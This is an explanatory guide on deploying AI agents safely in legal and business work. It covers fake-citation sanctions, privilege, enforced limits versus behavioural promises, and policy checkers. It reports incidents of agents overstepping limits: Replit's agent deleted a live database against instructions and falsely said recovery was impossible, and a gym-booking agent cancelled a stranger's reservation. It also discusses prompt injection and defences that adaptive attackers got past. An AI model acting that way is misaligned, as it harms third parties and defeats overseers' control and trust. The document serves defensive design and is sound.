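- In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case, the court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, extended one of the suspensions to the immigration courts.
- In a Mississippi fee dispute, both sides cited invented cases. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.
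- Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) makes clear that four invented cases were only part of the reason. The lawyer had also neglected clients and owed one couple $625,000 for malpractice.

These penalties often punish dishonesty as well as the original error. The Ninth Circuit wrote that it might have imposed lighter penalties on the two immigration lawyers if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. Having an agent draft a reply to a judge's question about a suspicious citation is therefore at least as dangerous as having it draft the brief.

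### What the count says about error rates

The database shows that invented citations are a recurring problem, including in filings by lawyers. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer and 885 involving people who represented themselves. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The 361 cases cannot show how often AI gets a citation wrong, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers wrote with AI. They would be 0.04% of the total if US lawyers filed a million such documents in those months, and 0.7% if they filed 50,000. Both figures would leave out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision.

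The increase is equally hard to interpret. Lawyers may be making more mistakes or using AI more, and judges and opponents now know what to look for. The database also doesn't show which tools are worst, because courts named the tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT was the most common, as expected of the most popular chatbot, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold specifically to lawyers.

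Totals also depend on what the compiler includes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts suspected and disputed incidents alongside confirmed ones. Lee puts 64% of the 100 entries in a category for people and companies without a lawyer, but warns that this does not mean they make more errors than lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales this year. The search also covered other misuse, including a police officer's request that Microsoft's Copilot write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could.

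To estimate an error rate, researchers must ask a fixed set of questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one such test by Varun Magesh and colleagues, whose 2025 article found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But the researchers tested 2024 versions, and they counted as hallucinations answers that cited a real case for a claim it does not support. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current tool invents a case.

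### Privileged documents

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Disclosing a protected document can waive the protection, and the opponent may then use the document and sometimes demand others on the same subject.

Suppose an agent hands over 80,000 emails to an opponent, including 12 in which the company's lawyer explains why the company will probably lose. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a disclosure in a federal case does not waive attorney-client privilege if it was inadvertent, the company took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the company promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. According to the rule's official note, screening documents with advanced software may count as a reasonable step. A company that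 never tested its agent would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection because it lets a court order in advance that disclosures connected with the case do not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. The order also applies in other federal and state cases. A lawyer should ask for this order before an agent produces any documents.

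Neither provision restores secrecy. The opponent may have to return the 12 emails, but its lawyers now know which argument worries the company most and can look for other evidence to support it. Rule 502(b) also covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, so it does not apply if an agent negotiating a sale attaches the same emails to a message to the buyer.

An upload to an AI tool can itself be a disclosure. Two US rulings from February 2026 reached different results. In United States v. Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud had used Claude to write reports about possible defences and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could read the reports because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy did not guarantee confidentiality, and the defendant's lawyers had not asked for them. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan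 magistrate judge let a woman who was representing herself withhold her ChatGPT material, treating it as work product and ChatGPT as a tool.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Sharing advice with almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, while work product usually loses protection only if it reaches an opponent or becomes likely to. The woman in Michigan was also preparing her own case, whereas the executive had lawyers, but they had not directed his research. Neither ruling settles what happens when a law firm's agent uses a paid service whose provider has promised to keep the firm's data confidential.

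The UK's Upper Tribunal was stricter about public tools in a 2026 immigration case. It said that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. Technically this is an overstatement, since strangers cannot normally read another user's chats. A firm in England should still design its agent to comply with this reading, because a tribunal that shares it could report the firm's lawyers to their regulator. The firm also needs to know where its summarising tool sends documents before it can rate the tool's risk.

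### A missed appeal deadline

Missing an appeal deadline can be harder to undo than disclosing a privileged email, which can at least be returned. In Bowles v. Russell (2007), the US Supreme Court held that courts could not accept an appeal filed two days late, even though the judge had caused the delay.

Keith Bowles, a prisoner in Ohio, lost a federal district court challenge to his murder conviction and missed the deadline to appeal. A federal statute let the judge reopen the time to appeal for 14 days. The judge mistakenly gave Bowles 17, and his lawyer filed on day 16. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the appeal court had no power to hear the case, because Congress had set the limit by statute and courts could not make exceptions for fairness.

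Some deadlines are less strict. The Supreme Court decided in 2017 that missing a time limit found only in court rules does not remove a court's power to hear a case, and an opponent who fails to object may lose the right to. But an agent that enters deadlines in a calendar handles both kinds, and their entries look the same.

An agent that records the wrong appeal deadline can leave a firm little time to fix the mistake. The loser of a federal civil case normally has 30 days from the entry of judgment to appeal, or 60 if the US government is a party. Suppose the judgment mentions a federal agency, and the agent wrongly treats it as a party and records day 60 as the deadline. The lawyer files the appeal on the afternoon of day 60 and learns that it is a month late. That is also the last day to request an extension, so the lawyer has a few hours to ask for one, and the judge can refuse.

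Anyone at the firm could have corrected the entry without harm during the first 30 days. But a wrong date is easy to miss because an empty day in the calendar looks normal. As with payments, whoever checks the date should use the original document, here the judgment, rather than the agent's entry.

### Professional duties in the US and England

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently. They must also check its output, keep clients' information confidential, and charge reasonable fees. A lawyer must get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Managers must set clear policies and supervise how staff use the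 tools.

The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task. This flexibility suits research and drafting better than it suits agents, because a firm can easily require lawyers to "review AI output" without ever deciding whether its agent may send an email.

UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI but did not adopt one. Rule 11 already makes lawyers responsible for what they sign, so a second certificate may add little beyond a reminder.

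In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled in Ayinde v Haringey that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure they do. Lawyers who fail in these duties can face public criticism, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. In a second case heard with Ayinde, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on the client's research.

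In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed stricter rules on AI use for evidence than for legal arguments. Lawyers would not generally have to declare AI use in legal arguments if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, they would have to declare that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence. The distinction is sensible because judges have no way to look up what a witness would have said without AI, as they can with a cited case.

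### Is a lawyer's review enough?

Many lawyers would say none of this calls for new controls, because a lawyer reviews the work before it goes out. Partners have always signed documents that juniors drafted. An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to catch, since searching for it takes a minute, and a lawyer who skips the search risks their licence.

Most of the lawyers in the sanctions cases seem not to have checked the citations at all, and a lawyer who catches a fake before filing never appears in the database, so these cases are not evidence that careful review fails. In LNU v. Blanche, the two lawyers eventually conceded that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission and that they themselves had filed the briefs without checking the citations, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

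However, every one of those lawyers already had a duty to check and still did not do it. Several had practical reasons, apart from tiredness and misplaced trust. The local lawyer in the winery case said he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the false briefs. He still had to pay about $14,000, and the judge found that he "failed to meaningfully participate in the case" (Keckley, 2026, *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K*). In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said the filing had arrived at the last minute (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The lawyer in Flycatcher had cancelled his subscription to a legal database and said he could not verify some of the citations, but he filed them anyway.

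*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that the reference apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search. The prosecutor may not have set out to use AI. Judges do not reliably catch such errors. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

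Software can make part of the review compulsory. A program can look up every citation in a legal database before a brief reaches the filing system, and block the brief if any cited case does not exist. But it would struggle to tell whether a real case supports the argument. The suspended Ohio lawyer misrepresented seven real cases in the same brief as the four invented ones, and someone had to read the real cases to discover this.

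A lawyer also has to review the text before it takes effect, so review doesn't help if the agent can accept a contract by itself. Some actions can't be fully reviewed. No lawyer will read all 80,000 emails before the agent produces them. If 12 are privileged and the lawyer reads a random sample of 1,000, the sample has only about a 14% chance of including any of the 12. Searching for the names of the company's lawyers would find more, but it would miss an email in which one manager repeats a lawyer's advice to another without naming the lawyer.

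## How an enforced limit differs from a promise about behaviour

A tired or careless lawyer may fail to check citations despite a duty to do so, but software can still block a brief that cites nonexistent cases. A company that deploys an agent can likewise choose between relying on the agent to follow a rule and using software to block actions that would break it.

An enforced limit is a restriction that software or credentials outside the model apply, whatever the model outputs. A behavioural promise is an assurance that the model will choose to act well. The two are easy to confuse because people describe them in the same words. "The agent can't refund more than $500" may refer to a setting in the payment software or to a sentence in the agent's instructions.

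### Five forms of promise

| Promise | What it gives | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message | Quick, cheap control over everyday behaviour, in plain language | The model outputs the forbidden tool call and the software runs it |
| Safety training: training that rewards the model for refusing harmful requests | A general tendency to refuse, even in situations the company never thought of | The software runs the call, and the company has to wait for a better model |
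| Published model policy: a developer's description of how its models should behave | A standard against which customers can judge the model | The developer may correct a later model, but the action stands |
| Benchmark score: the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the model completed | A measured rate, useful for comparing models | Nothing, because the score already allowed for some failures |
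| Vendor's warranty: a contractual promise about the product | A legal claim against the vendor | The company may recover some money later, often only up to a cap in the contract |

A system prompt and safety training change what the model tends to output, but a published policy, a score and a warranty do not. The warranty is still worth negotiating because it is the only one of the five that pays for a mistake. However, money is the most it can give a client who has lost the right to appeal. A company should also check whether the warranty covers prompt injection.

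### Every output, or most outputs

An enforced refund limit of $500 means that the software never pays a larger refund, whatever the model outputs. This holds even if the model misreads an invoice, an attacker takes control of it, or the vendor replaces it with a new version. A promise about behaviour means that the model rarely requests a larger refund on inputs like those in the tests. It needs new tests after each update, and tests can't cover every attacker.

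Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that when a developer trains a model never to do something, that promise holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the context.

A company can check whether it has an enforced limit or only a promise by assuming that the model has just output the worst possible tool call and asking what would block it. A setting in the payment software or a missing permission is a limit, but if the company is counting on the model never to output such a call, it has only a promise. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have an enforced limit, since their own systems must be able to reject a customer's bad order.

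Testing alone cannot make an agent's promise to follow a rule equivalent to an enforced limit. An agent that passes 3,000 tests without breaking the rule could still have a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of passing every test. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work.

### What the authorisation theorem guarantees

Two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have stated precisely what an enforced limit can guarantee. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, define a "finite action calculus", which is a formal version of an allowed action set. It has four parts:

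- A, a finite list of action types
- T, the types of argument that actions take, such as a dollar amount or an order number
- P, the policy conditions
- σ (sigma), a function that looks at an action, its arguments and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny"

The context consists of facts such as who is logged in and how much the agent has already refunded today. Software outside the model has to supply these facts.

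The model first proposes an action from the list, in a fixed format. A policy checker that contains no language model then computes σ. If the result is "allow", a separate program turns the proposal into a real tool call. The model never calls an important tool directly.

Suppose the retailer from earlier gives its refund agent a list A with three actions: read an order, draft a reply and issue a refund. The conditions in P limit each refund to $500 and each day's total to $2,000. If the model proposes a refund of $4,500, σ returns "deny". If it proposes changing a payout account, nothing happens, because that action is not in A. The calculus has no third result for "ask a person", but Bhattarai and Vu get the same effect by making a user's confirmation a separate action that must come first.

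Their theorem is that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action that is missing from A or that σ denies. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that an action runs only if it passes the checker and that the checker passes only what σ allows. A persuasive email can change what the model proposes, but the checker will still reject an amount of $4,500 if the limit is $500.

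The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The checker is deterministic and contains no language model.** The same proposal in the same context always gets the same answer. A second AI model that reviews the first one's proposals does not qualify, because text that fools one may fool both.
- **Every route to the action goes through the checker.** Security engineers call this complete mediation. If the refund agent also has a browser that is logged in to the shop's bank, it can send money without using the refund tool.
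- **The surrounding software is correct.** If the checker reads "4500" as cents and the payment program reads it as dollars, a refund that the checker approved as $45 goes out as $4,500.

For the limit to be useful, the facts in the context must also be true and the policy must match what the company wants, although the theorem holds without either condition. If an agent may pay only approved suppliers but can also edit the list of suppliers, it can add a thief to the list, and the checker will allow the payment because it follows the policy.

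Bhattarai and Vu describe their result as "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". The refund agent could still pay $450 four times a day to people who are owed nothing, because each refund and the daily total are within the limits. It could also write that a customer is owed $4,500, and an employee who believed it could send the money by hand.

### What 99.9% adherence means

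Even an agent that follows its instructions 99.9% of the time will break them about twice a day on average if it takes 2,000 actions a day (2,000 × 0.001 = 2). If the actions are independent, the chance of a day without any violation is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Adherence | Expected violations per day | Chance of a day with none | Expected violations per year |
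|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | About 2 in a billion | 7,300 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 13.5% | 730 |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 81.9% | 73 |
| 99.999% | 0.02 | 98.0% | About 7 |

Many of these violations would be trivial, such as a reply longer than the instructions allow. Whether 73 a year is acceptable depends on the worst thing one of them could do. That rate may be fine for an agent that sorts support tickets, but not for one that can change suppliers' bank details.

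Real violations are also not independent. If a model misapplies the rule on gift cards, it will probably get every gift card refund wrong that day. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of violations, but it gives the company more days with none and some much worse days. A run of clean days is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### How well agents follow written policies

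τ-bench is a well-known family of tests that measure whether agents follow written policies. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released the first version in June 2024. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or online shop and uses tools to change bookings or orders, while following explicit rules on matters such as refunds and change fees. Researchers usually report how many tasks an agent completes on one attempt and how many it completes on all of several attempts.

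Leading models routinely complete more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks on one attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. They do much worse on a newer set called τ-Banking, in which the agent has to find the bank's rules among 698 documents. The best model completed 25.5% of these tasks when Sierra released them in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later completed 37.4%, but only 20.6% on all four attempts. Searching is only part of the difficulty, since models at launch completed no more than about 40% even when Sierra gave them the right documents.

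Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used a similar design with more repetition. They wrote 507 tasks for agents in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Each area has its own written policy of 945 to 3,684 words. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task and checked the final records, including whether the agent had changed anything it should have left alone.

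Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 66.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 47.5% in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 completed 57.4% on an average attempt but only 17.6% in all 20. A company that compared only the average figures would miss most of the difference in reliability.

These results also show that the agent's failures are far from independent. If Claude Opus 5 had the same independent 66.5% chance on every attempt, it would complete about 0.03% of the tasks 20 times in a row. It actually completed 47.5% of them 20 times in a row, because it nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others. A company can therefore test each type of task separately and give the agent only those it completes every time.

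An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. In most failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or a failed search. A more dangerous failure is a wrong change to the records, such as an update to the wrong customer's order. Li and colleagues put 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures in this category, or about 0.7% of all its attempts. For o3-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, the equivalent figure is about 22%. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers gave each failure only one category. Even at 0.7%, an agent that handles 2,000 similar tasks a day would make about 13 wrong changes.

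Sierra found that many models completed the right actions and then took extra ones without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. The simulated customers in Li and colleagues' tasks are cooperative. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which covers ten areas of work, made the simulated customers emotional, and the agents' performance fell substantially. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, repeats the airline test continuously because a score reflects both the model and the company running it, according to its *τ²-Bench* page.

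### Why attackers make it worse

An adherence rate is an average over ordinary inputs, so it doesn't measure how an agent behaves when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a malicious email succeeds against an agent 1% of the time. An attacker who sends 500 such emails has a 1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then reuse the version that worked, and its success rate against the next company may be far above 1%.

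Researchers have proposed many defences meant to make models ignore injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that determined attackers who adapted their methods got past most of the published defences they tried.

Bhattarai and Vu conclude that training alone can never reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks where each part came from, because an attacker can copy any label or phrase the developer uses. The model therefore has to infer from the content which parts are instructions, and the attacker controls some of that content.

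The chance that an agent falls for an attack could be very small, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce it. Each failed attempt also gives the company an opportunity to notice and block the attacker. But nobody can reliably quantify the remaining risk, because it depends on what attackers will try next.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

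The freeze and the instructions were promises, because the agent still had access to the live database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. The agent had also told him he could not restore the data, but he then restored it himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the database that the agent uses during development from the live one. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the change was meant "to prevent this categorically". "Categorically" is justified if the agent's credentials don't work on the live database, because then nothing the agent outputs can delete it. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent only plans and chats. That mode is an enforced limit if Replit's software removes the agent's tools, but only a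 promise if the agent is just instructed not to use them.

### The agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who used an agent to book his gym classes. According to Willison (2026), the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal assistants, and used the model Claude Opus 4.6. It had already found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

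Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked an AI agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which worked. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the agent's report: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already". Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, but it could not.

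The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice in response the next day, pointing out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with the user's intent. It advised individuals to avoid giving agents broad access and to review agents' actions, particularly those that could affect other people.

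Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The notice relies on the ABC's account, so it does not settle the matter. It does describe a fairly common weakness, though. The gym's software apparently never checked whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse to do this. He may be right, but the gym cannot choose which model its customers use. A check on who owns each reservation would stop every agent, even one running on an old model, and any human who found the same flaw.

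Andrew could have limited his agent too. If its tools had only let it book and cancel classes in his own name, it could only have reported that the list was full. His agent had a general web browser, which set no such limit, so he was relying on the model's judgement and the gym's software, and both failed.

### Singapore's advice on choosing controls

IMDA advises companies to consider deterministic system-level safeguards before prompt-based ones, especially for riskier actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the company can block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. If the agent must follow steps in a fixed order, the company can build that order into the workflow. For example, the software might keep the refund tool locked until it has recorded that the goods were returned.

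IMDA adds the practical point that different users tend to write different safeguards into their prompts. One team might tell its agent "never delete customer records", while another writes "be careful with customer data". A system-level rule applies to both agents.

However, IMDA says that model-based safeguards can be the most effective choice when a risk is hard to define with fixed rules. Its example is harmful content, which takes too many forms for a list of forbidden words to cover.

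### The case for relying on behaviour

Fixed rules cannot account for intent. A $450 refund may be fair or fraudulent, and a rule based only on the amount treats both the same. A model can process the whole conversation and detect that the customer has described the damage in three different ways.

IMDA describes a test, run by Google and Singaporean government agencies, in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases the agent put irrelevant personal details on the form, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. A rule could block a particular field, but whether a medical condition is relevant depends on the programme and the applicant. With records of the agent's reasoning, the testers could write more specific instructions. These are a promise about behaviour, not an enforced limit, but they are probably the best remedy available.

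Good rules are also hard to write, because the right permissions change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745, an entry in a list of software problems. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it. A company that cannot predict its employees' requests will either permit too much or keep blocking useful work.

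Limits are even harder to enforce on computer use agents. A rule about clicks is useless when the same click can order lunch or approve a loan, so the company has to apply the limit elsewhere, such as to the messages the browser sends to the website.

Bhattarai and Vu agree that the rules are difficult to write and that cautious ones will sometimes block legitimate actions. They propose that a good system should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions, which is a target rather than a measured result. Even if a company met it, blocking an agent from locking one stolen account in 20 could do serious damage, while the same error rate on refunds would mostly create extra work for the help desk.

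Enforced limits can fail too. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but no software connected it to the trading system, and the gym presumably thought its customers could cancel only their own reservations. An enforced limit can be relied on only as far as it has been tested. But a deterministic checker is easier to test than a model, which may pass a test once and fail it the next time. The checker always gives the same answer to the same input, so a tester who finds a hole can reproduce it and confirm that the repair works.

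The strongest argument for promises is that better-behaved models fail less. Wrong changes fell from about 22% of attempts with o3-pro to 0.7% with Claude Opus 5. No company could have achieved that by adding rules to the older model, because rules would have blocked many of the wrong changes without producing the right ones.

### What each is good for

An enforced limit caps how much an agent can lose on its worst day, but losses on an ordinary day depend on the model's behaviour. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 50 refunds a day, averaging $30. If the model gets 10% of them wrong, the shop loses $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year. At 1%, it loses about $5,500 a year. This is a good reason to pay for the better model, and a benchmark score is a reasonable way to choose it.

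The payment software's daily limit cuts the most a successful attacker could take in a weekend from $1.8 million to $8,000, whichever model the shop uses. Using the better model without the limit would leave it at $1.8 million.

A company should not lower an action's tier because a model scores well or a vendor is confident. For a safety-critical action, it should first look for a limit that makes the worst outcome tolerable, then use instructions, training and tests to reduce the mistakes the limit still allows. For a minor action, a promise about behaviour is often enough. For example, maintaining a limit on the length of meeting summaries would take more effort than dealing with an occasional long one.

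A fixed rule cannot block some harmful actions without also blocking good ones. For example, a law firm cannot write a rule that blocks only bad advice, but it can withhold the tool that sends advice to clients.

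## How to write the allowed action set

Withholding a tool is the simplest way to limit an agent, but some agents need a dangerous tool to do their job. An agent that pays invoices, for example, needs a payment tool, so its allowed action set has to specify which payments it may make, precisely enough for software to check. A manager who can't program should still be able to read the set, because somebody has to judge whether the limits are right.

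The steps are:

1. Write down the task, and what a person would do to complete it, before looking at the available tools.
2. Refuse every action the list doesn't mention.
3. Replace broad tools with narrow ones that each do one job.
4. Constrain each argument of each tool.
5. Limit totals, the rate of actions and their order.
6. Give each action one of three outcomes: allow, ask a person, or refuse.
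7. Name an owner and an expiry date.

### Start from the task

A clerk needs only four tools to pay an invoice: one to read the invoice, one to find the purchase order (the record of what the company agreed to buy), one to look up the vendor and one to make the payment. A company that starts from the available tools rather than the task will tend to keep any that look useful. If its accounting software offers 60 tools, a cautious manager might remove the ten that look dangerous and leave 50.

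*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tool it needs for its current step. In the paper's example, an agent calculates a total cost and then emails the result. It has no access to the email tool while it calculates, so malicious text can't make it send an email during that step. The paper also suggests that the agent's role, such as research analyst, should set a wider limit on what it may ever do.

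IMDA advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who can't approve purchase orders shouldn't be able to deploy an agent that approves them.

If a broad tool is left in place as a backup, an agent may use it before trying all the narrow ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each of which could be done with any of three narrow tools or three broad ones. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases while at least one narrow tool was still untried.

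Temporary errors, such as a lost connection, made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, but switched to one in 35 cases after two narrow tools failed. Newer models may do better, but a company that removes the broad tool doesn't have to rely on that.

### Allow lists and deny lists

A deny list is quicker to write than an allow list, and it lets the agent do useful things nobody thought of. It suits a personal assistant whose tasks change every hour.

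However, an agent can often cause the same harm in several ways. If a shop blocks the tool that deletes customers, the agent may still be able to overwrite a customer's name and address with blanks. Software updates also add new tools, and a deny list permits each one until someone blocks it.

Mistakes are easier to find in an allow list than in a deny list. If an allow list leaves out something an employee needs, the employee will probably complain that day. Nobody complains about a gap in a deny list, so it can stay open until an accident or an attacker reveals it. This is a good reason to accept the extra work of an allow list for safety-critical actions. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts a new action that no approval policy covers, or when nobody is available to approve it.

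A few deny rules are still useful on top of an allow list. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds policies from permits, requirements and forbids. An action runs only if at least one permit covers it, it meets every requirement that applies, and no forbid blocks it. If a manager carelessly adds a permit to edit vendor records, a forbid on changing bank details still applies.

The policy also has to handle missing information. Suppose a payment requires that the vendor's bank details haven't changed for 30 days. If the change log is offline, a badly written check will find no changes and pass. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by refusing any action when the data needed for the decision is missing or malformed.

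### Replace broad tools

A broad tool lets an agent do many things besides the job it was meant for, as these examples show.

| Broad tool | What the agent needs to do | Narrow replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A shell, which runs any typed command | Restart a stuck print server | A tool that restarts that server and takes no arguments |
| A browser | Collect invoices from a supplier's website | A tool that downloads unpaid invoices from that supplier |
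| "Run any query" on a database | Find out how much the company still owes on an order | A tool that takes an order number and returns the unpaid balance |

Policy-checking software often can't determine what a shell command will do. When Sankar and colleagues tested agents under attack, 13% of the calls their software blocked were to tools like the shell. It blocked all of these calls because it couldn't determine their effects.

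Allowing only certain commands can still let through actions that no one approved. IMDA gives an example from CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent. A developer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and a later command might begin the same way but add a second instruction that writes a file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if it detects something suspicious. A tool that can only download documentation doesn't need this protection, because it can't run the second instruction.

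For a task that comes up only twice a year, building a narrow tool usually costs more than having an employee do the work.

### Constrain each argument

In *ToolFence* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, each argument in a call is either fixed before the agent starts, copied from a particular field in the result of a particular tool, or left to the agent. Only arguments that can't do much harm belong in the last group. For example, an agent could choose the wording of a payment's internal note, but not the account that receives the money.

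A copied value is only as reliable as its source. A thief can forge both an invoice and the email it came in, so the software should compare the invoiced amount with a record that outsiders can't edit, such as the purchase order.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, show how these constraints work together when a user asks an agent to "Pay my Acme invoice". The agent has to read the list of invoices before it can pay. The policy fixes the vendor as Acme and requires the amount to match an invoice on the list.

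### Limit totals, rate and order

A limit on each action doesn't restrict how often the agent repeats it. Overspending is a familiar problem even when agents don't handle payments: *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets for computing. For payments, *APEX* (2026) gives a simple daily check. The software refuses a payment if:

spent today + this payment > daily budget

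This check can fail in several ways, such as when the agent submits two payments at the same time. Suppose the budget is $40,000 and the agent has spent $36,000. If it submits two $3,000 payments at once, the software may add each one separately to the $36,000, get $39,000 both times, and approve both, which brings the total to $42,000. The payment system in *AESP* (2026) prevents this by checking the total and reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

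A payment may also time out without showing whether it went through. The software should keep counting it against the limit until someone finds out, as Sankar and colleagues do with any limited allowance.

If an agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent's budget should come out of the first one's. Otherwise, each could spend the full amount. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for coordinating agents that deducts budgets this way, but an early version accepted negative amounts. Giving the second agent a budget of −$10,000 would have added $10,000 to the first one's. A payment tool also needs to reject negative amounts, because a "payment" of −$5,000 could reduce the running total and let the agent spend $5,000 over its limit.

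Some actions have no amount to add up, so the policy has to limit how often an agent can take them, for example by capping the number of accounts it can disable in an hour. The policy can also require the agent to take steps in a fixed order. In one set of tests by Sankar and colleagues, their software stopped 1,702 calls, 411 of which came too early, for example before the agent had identified the customer.

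An agent's use of information is harder to limit than its spending. An agent with access to calendars, emails and contacts might work out that two companies plan to merge, even if no single document mentions it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's combined use of information to what its task requires. A company can cap the number of records an agent reads each day, but a few records may be enough to reveal the merger.

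### Allow, ask or refuse

The authorisation theorem in the previous section used a function with only two results, allow and deny. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, which describes software for running agents, add a third:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

The function D takes four inputs and returns one of the three outcomes in braces. PROMPT means asking a person for approval. The inputs are:

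- **T, the tools.** The agent has proposed one of these, such as the tool that pays an invoice.
- **A, the arguments.** These are the details the model has filled in, such as an amount of $4,200.
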